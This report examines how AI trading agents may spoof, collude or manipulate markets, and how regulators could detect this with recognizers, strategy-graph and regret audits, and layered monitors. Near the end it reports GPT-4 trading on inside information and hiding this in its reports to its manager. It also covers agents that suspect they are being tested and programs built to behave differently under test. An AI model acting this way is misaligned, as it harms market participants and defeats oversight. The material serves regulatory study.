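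By June 2026 Breeden's view had shifted. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does was unrealistic and that new accountability rules might be necessary. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞 (2026) reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* that regulators still need a human to be responsible for the model, even if nobody approves each trade.

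Breeden's most immediate worry was AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. In trading, she was mainly concerned that AI agents might all react alike and make a crisis worse. She suggested building public policy goals into the agents' objectives and adding kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a market. These measures might contain a crash, but they would do little to stop a program that made a few thousand dollars a day from fake bids.

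Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr had warned in February 2025 that AI agents told to maximize profits might converge on coordinated manipulation.

The head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the country's market abuse rules, also described a change of approach in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). He said the authority was putting more emphasis on competition, collaboration and risks to the whole system because AI was developing faster than traditional regulation.

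Goldstein argued to central bankers that regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. His learning programs sustained collusion without either, so this reason no longer holds when programs do the trading. He thinks the case for changing this approach is even stronger for coordinated manipulation, which can destabilize prices as well as make them less accurate.

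He explains why the current test may miss harmful behaviour but doesn't propose a replacement. His argument also applies more directly to competition law than to European market abuse law, which can already cover misleading orders without proof of intent. His evidence comes from simulations, so it is a stronger reason to prepare for the problem than to believe that markets already have it.

In its latest assessment, the Bank considers the use of autonomous agents in systemically important financial functions still limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey in which 46 per cent of responding financial firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee identified accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved issues when automated transactions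 go wrong. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

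## Detecting manipulation that nobody planned

At Michael Coscia's trial, prosecutors had a programmer's testimony about a decoy, and cancellation rules that a jury could read. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that American courts prefer this kind of evidence because they cannot read sellers' minds. Without it, collusion is hard to distinguish from firms independently taking account of their rivals. An investigator will find no messages or motive in a simple learning program, but can still study its orders and how the market responded, and can copy the program and run it again.

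### Recognizing the pattern

Spotting spoofing in order records requires knowing which orders came from the same trader and in what sequence. Someone who buys shares, places three bids, sells the shares and then cancels the bids looks like a spoofer. The same actions in a different sequence may look innocent. In a study that Byrd cites, a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump but not spoofing.

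Byrd trained a neural network to recognize spoofing in simulated markets that contained his hand-written spoofer. He cut each trader's orders and cancellations into sequences of 20 actions, which gave him about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2 per cent of them from the spoofer. The network scored each sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). On roughly 520,000 sequences held out for testing, the version he chose wrongly flagged 36 honest sequences and missed one of about 17,000 spoofing ones.

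For each action, the network needed only the type (order or cancellation) and the side (buy or sell). In a comparison using another type of network, prices alone were useless, and the network missed more than nine in ten spoofing sequences when given only order sizes.

A recognizer would probably do much worse in a real market. Byrd labelled a sequence as spoofing if his spoofer had produced it, so the network only had to learn one trader's habits. His simulated population also had no separate group of market makers, whose constant cancellations are the honest behaviour most easily mistaken for spoofing. The recognizer did at least give high scores to the learning program, which was not in its training data.

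#### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good recognizer produces mostly false alerts if manipulation is rare. If one sequence in 1,000 is manipulative, a recognizer that catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of honest sequences will produce about 11 false alerts for every true one.

| | Sequences | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
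| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only about one alert in twelve is correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent. At the error rates in Byrd's test, a million sequences would produce only about 70 false alerts, but those rates come from a single simulated market.

Investigators can do better by adding up the alerts for each trader. An honest trader with 500 sequences would set off about five alerts, and a constant spoofer about 450. This works only if false alarms occur at random. A market maker whose ordinary routine resembles spoofing will set off alerts repeatedly.

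#### Correcting the reward

Byrd also used the recognizer to discourage spoofing during training. In one version, he multiplied the program's profit on a sale by one minus the recognizer's score, so a $100 profit after a sequence that scored 0.9 counted as $10. In another, he left the reward unchanged. Before each choice, the recognizer scored the sequence that each possible action would create, and he multiplied that action's estimated value by one minus the score.

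As a side effect, the second method makes suspicious actions that lose money more attractive. For example, an action worth −$10 with a score of 0.9 counts as −$1.

| Program | Average score | Program's daily profit | Daily loss of the nine slower imbalance traders, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bids or cancellations | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| No guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Corrected reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
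| Corrected choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Both guided programs made about a third of the unguided program's profit and avoided its rare catastrophic losses. Byrd concludes that they learned to trade profitably without spoofing.

The last column gives some reason to doubt this. The slower imbalance traders still lost nearly fifty times as much as they did to the program that could not place bids. Perhaps honest bids also move the price in this market and the imbalance traders react badly to them. Or perhaps the guided programs found a way to mislead others that the recognizer did not flag. Byrd defines spoofing in this experiment as a high score, and he accepts that his method can inhibit only what the recognizer detects. Programs that keep learning can also adapt to a detector.

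### Measuring what the orders did

Another approach is to measure the effects of orders rather than what they look like. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on cryptocurrency orders, which didn't require examples of past spoofing. The network uses 31 measurements of the market, including the size of recent orders and their distance from the current price, to predict how the price will move after each new order. They use this prediction to calculate what a spoofer would expect to gain by placing the order, and the network is fast enough to do this live.

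Genuine large orders move the price too, so this is most useful for narrowing a search. An investigator could start with the orders that would have been most profitable as spoofs, then check which of them the trader cancelled soon after trading on the other side.

It is harder to establish how far the price would have moved without a particular program's orders. Suppose the price rises by an average of 1.2 cents in the ten seconds after the program bids. If it rises by 0.9 cents at similar moments when the program does not bid, the bids can explain only about 0.3 cents of the rise. Choosing "similar moments" is difficult because the program may respond to signs of a coming rise that the investigator has overlooked.

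A learning program may offer a better comparison than a human suspect would, because records of its random actions in training may show how its bids affect the price. If it trained only in a simulator, though, those records show only how its bids affect prices in the simulator.

#### Losses that pay off elsewhere

Momentum ignition and benchmark manipulation use real trades, which may lose money, so an investigator has to find out whether the program's owner held another position that gained from the price change. For example, a program might lose $10,000 by buying shares at high prices and selling them at lower ones, while its owner makes $90,000 on options on the same shares.

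A hedge can also produce a loss on one position and a gain on another, but a hedge reduces risk. If the options gain value when the share price rises, buying shares as well adds to the owner's risk, so hedging does not explain the purchases. This test is less decisive in the Jane Street dispute, because the firm's morning purchases did offset part of its bet that the index would fall.

These checks require records from several markets. Haque (2026) writes in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

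### Experimenting on the program

An investigator with a copy of the program can change one thing at a time. For example, they can hide the program's large bids from the imbalance traders and check whether the bids still make money, as in the test described earlier.

Hiding the bids is a cleaner test than removing the imbalance traders, since removing them would also take away their ordinary buying and selling. It still doesn't prove wrongdoing, because an honest market maker also earns less if some of its customers can't see its quotes.

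For collusion, the equivalent experiment is Calvano's forced price cut, in which researchers make one program undercut its rival and watch for retaliation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) extends this by freezing two pricing programs and recording what each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. Each pair leads to exactly one next pair, so the results form a map on which every route ends in a pair, or a cycle of pairs, that repeats forever.

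Two sellers that can each charge a low, middle or high price have nine possible pairs of prices. If they compete, every pair can lead straight to both charging the low price. In one collusive arrangement, both normally charge the high price. If either charges anything else, both charge the low price for the next round and then return to the high price. Every route back to high prices therefore passes through the pair in which both prices are low. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for bottlenecks like this.

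Researchers trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, giving each program 15 prices to choose from. The programs' profits tended to be higher when more routes passed through a single price pair (correlation 0.67). Another sign of collusion was that few price pairs led directly to the final outcome. Among the most collusive programs that gave a lot of weight to future profits, a single price pair typically lay on the routes from 223 of the 224 others.

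An authority could use this method without knowing the sellers' costs, the demand for their products, or even which prices are high. But for the same reason, a bottleneck shows only where to look more closely. It may be an arbitrary response to a situation that rarely arose in training, and the map alone does not show whether the final price is above the competitive level. A correlation of 0.67 also leaves more than half of the variation in profits unexplained.

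The method can also miss collusion. If sellers punish a price cut by charging low prices forever, no route leads back to the high price, so the map looks competitive. This was true of 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive in the game with three prices, although the learning programs rarely behaved this way.

The number of situations to check also grows quickly with more sellers and longer memories. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of one round create 225 situations, but three sellers with a memory of two rounds create more than 11 million. The authority must also make sure the firm has handed over the program it really uses.

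Trading programs are harder to map because the next situation depends on many other people's orders as well as the programs' own choices. One situation can lead to several others, and estimating the probability of each takes market data or a simulator.

#### Do simulator tests carry over?

Goldstein's point that programs cannot distinguish the laboratory from the field holds for a table of Q-values. Once trained, Byrd's program responds the same way to the same seven conditions, whoever runs it.

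But the simulator may not produce the conditions that matter. Hartline and colleagues note that pricing programs take so many inputs that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations, and that the inputs in real use may be quite different from the simulated ones. For example, if simulated prices never fall far enough to reach a program's loss limit, the test won't show what the program does there. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars had software designed to cheat by behaving differently during official tests. A firm could design a trading program to do the same.

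Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested, even if no designer has told them. Claude Fable 5 did so in Andon Labs' business simulation. Good behaviour in a simulator is therefore weaker evidence about a language-model agent than about a Q-learner. An investigator could compare the agent's behaviour in the simulator with its live orders in similar conditions.

Language models' decisions are also harder to replay. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, describes a study that ran agents on identical financial tasks more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models were only 50 to 96 per cent repeatable. Some small models repeated themselves almost perfectly but were right only 20 to 42 per cent of the time. An investigator who reruns a suspicious decision once and gets a different answer therefore learns little and would need to rerun it many times.

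### Auditing profits that sellers pass up

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses data a pricing program records while in use, so it needs neither a simulator nor source code. The data are the price the program set, how much it sold, and how likely it was to choose each price. The audit uses them to estimate the program's *calibrated regret*, which is how much more the seller would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. A competitive seller should have little regret because it takes whatever extra profit it can find, while a colluding seller should have more because it keeps passing up the profit from undercutting its rival.

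In an invented example, a seller charged $10 on 50 days and $6 on another 50 days when its rival was cheaper. The table shows what it would have earned per day at each price, with the rival's prices unchanged.

| | At $6 | At $9 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days when it charged $10 | $240 | $350 | $300 |
| Days when it charged $6 | $200 | $100 | $60 |

The seller earned an average of $250 a day. The best single price for all 100 days, $9, would have earned $225 a day. But if the seller had charged $9 on the days it charged $10, and left its $6 days unchanged, it would have averaged $275. Its calibrated regret is therefore $25 a day, which a comparison with fixed prices would have missed.

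The audit estimates the profit at $9 from the occasions when the program happened to choose $9. If the program had a 2 per cent chance of choosing that price, each occasion counts fifty times. The original method therefore required programs to give every price some chance. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried. A seller that always avoids the number 13 can now pass if its regret would be low even on that assumption.

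Researchers have also proved that a test based on fixed prices is too weak. One seller can steer another's learning program into charging above competitive prices much of the time, and both can still pass the test.

#### The problem of unknown costs

An auditor usually doesn't know what a product costs the seller. Suppose a seller's cost is $4 a unit, and it sells 50 units a day at $10 but could sell 70 at $9. It earns $300 a day when it could earn $350 by cutting its price. But if the auditor thinks the cost might be $8, the seller appears to be competing, because at that cost it would earn $100 a day at $10 and only $70 at $9.

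Hartline, Wang and Zhang had two Q-learners compete for a million rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the audit allows regret up to 0.006, the seller fails when the auditor knows its cost but passes when the auditor accepts costs as high as 0.3. Regulators would need to investigate what costs are reasonable before relying on the audit.

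These programs had no memory of previous prices, so they could not have been following a scheme of rewards and punishments. Their high prices came from inaccurate estimates of what each price was worth. The audit that used the correct cost still flagged them, because it measures missed profit regardless of the cause. It could therefore catch both kinds of collusion that Dou and colleagues found, including the kind they attribute to "artificial stupidity".

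#### From prices to trades

Nobody seems to have tried the audit on traders, but the earlier example of two traders who hold back shows how it might work. The asset was underpriced by $12, and each trader bought 3 units when buying 4.5 would have earned $2.25 more. Either trader could claim to have thought the asset was underpriced by only $9, in which case buying 3 would have been the best response to a rival who bought 3. This is the problem of unknown costs again, but it is easier to solve here because an auditor can use the asset's later value to check whether the trader's supposed estimates were consistently too low.

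The audit would do little against spoofing. The offence is profiting by misleading people, and a program that does this may have zero regret.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends that regulators require programs in a market to have calibrated regret that shrinks towards zero, because regulators could check this from data without seeing anyone's code. The rule would apply to each seller separately, so a firm could comply whatever its rivals did. But it would also make sellers responsible for harmless mistakes, since a poorly designed program can set bad prices and have high regret without any rival benefiting.

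### What language-model agents leave behind

The reasons a language-model agent gives can be misleading as well as incomplete. The observability survey describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 inside information while it worked as a trader under pressure to perform. In most runs it traded on the information, and its reports to its manager usually concealed this. In another study the survey covers, the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still set prices above the competitive level, so even faithful reasoning may not reveal collusion.

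*AI Agent Observability in Finance* therefore ranks an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence, and records from an exchange or broker as the strongest. To reconstruct one decision, a reviewer needs five things:

- the information the agent used, with the time it arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link between the order and its purpose
- the version and settings of the model
- any human approval or override

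No study in the survey recorded more than three of the five, and few tracked what an agent stored in its memory. Suppose an agent saves the note "large bids help us sell" on Monday and spoofs on Thursday. Without a history of the agent's memory, a reviewer might see Thursday's orders and a bland explanation, but not the note that led to the orders.

Coordination between firms is the largest gap, since no study in the survey records it in a live market. If two firms' agents settle into mutual restraint, each firm's files show only one cautious trader. An exchange has both sets of orders but neither agent's inputs or reasoning. A regulator would have to collect and match both firms' records, and none of the supervisory texts in the survey prescribes a format for them. It is also unsettled whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts and memories as records.

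Language models have had mixed results as monitors. In one simulation, they relied on names that gave away each agent's role. They did noticeably worse once researchers removed the names, and a simple trained detector beat them. The survey suggests that an auditing agent should work only from records it cannot change, and that a person should approve its conclusions.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose monitors at several levels. Each program would have its own monitor, which could stop it within milliseconds. Another monitor would combine the orders from all of a firm's programs, and regulators and independent auditors would run monitors covering multiple firms. The higher levels matter because one program could place large bids while another sold the shares, and a monitor covering only one of them would detect nothing unusual. Kurshan and colleagues use spoofing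 to illustrate how existing detectors could fit together, but they have not tested the whole system.

### What exchanges and regulators use now

Exchanges already run software that compares orders with known patterns of abuse, and Nasdaq added deep learning to the surveillance of its American share market in 2019. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database the SEC required after the 2010 flash crash, lets American regulators follow orders in shares and options across exchanges. European trading firms also have to run their own surveillance.

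PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that regulators are now building their own AI tools, partly because they struggle to hire enough staff. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said that his agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* covers an event in Paris where ESMA's executive director discussed the ambitions and obstacles.

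In a speech prepared for October 2026, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, suggested that AI agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists kept making the difficult judgments. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* describes the plan as still under consideration. Such agents might make it easier to sort through thousands of false alerts, but they could also dismiss the few real ones.

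In *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, Davis (December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Exposure data could reveal a position that gains from a suspicious price change. Monitoring communication could catch agents that fix prices by email, but not two Q-learners that never exchange a message. To investigate the Q-learners, an authority would need copies of the programs or the data they record, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that firms have an interest in keeping both confidential.
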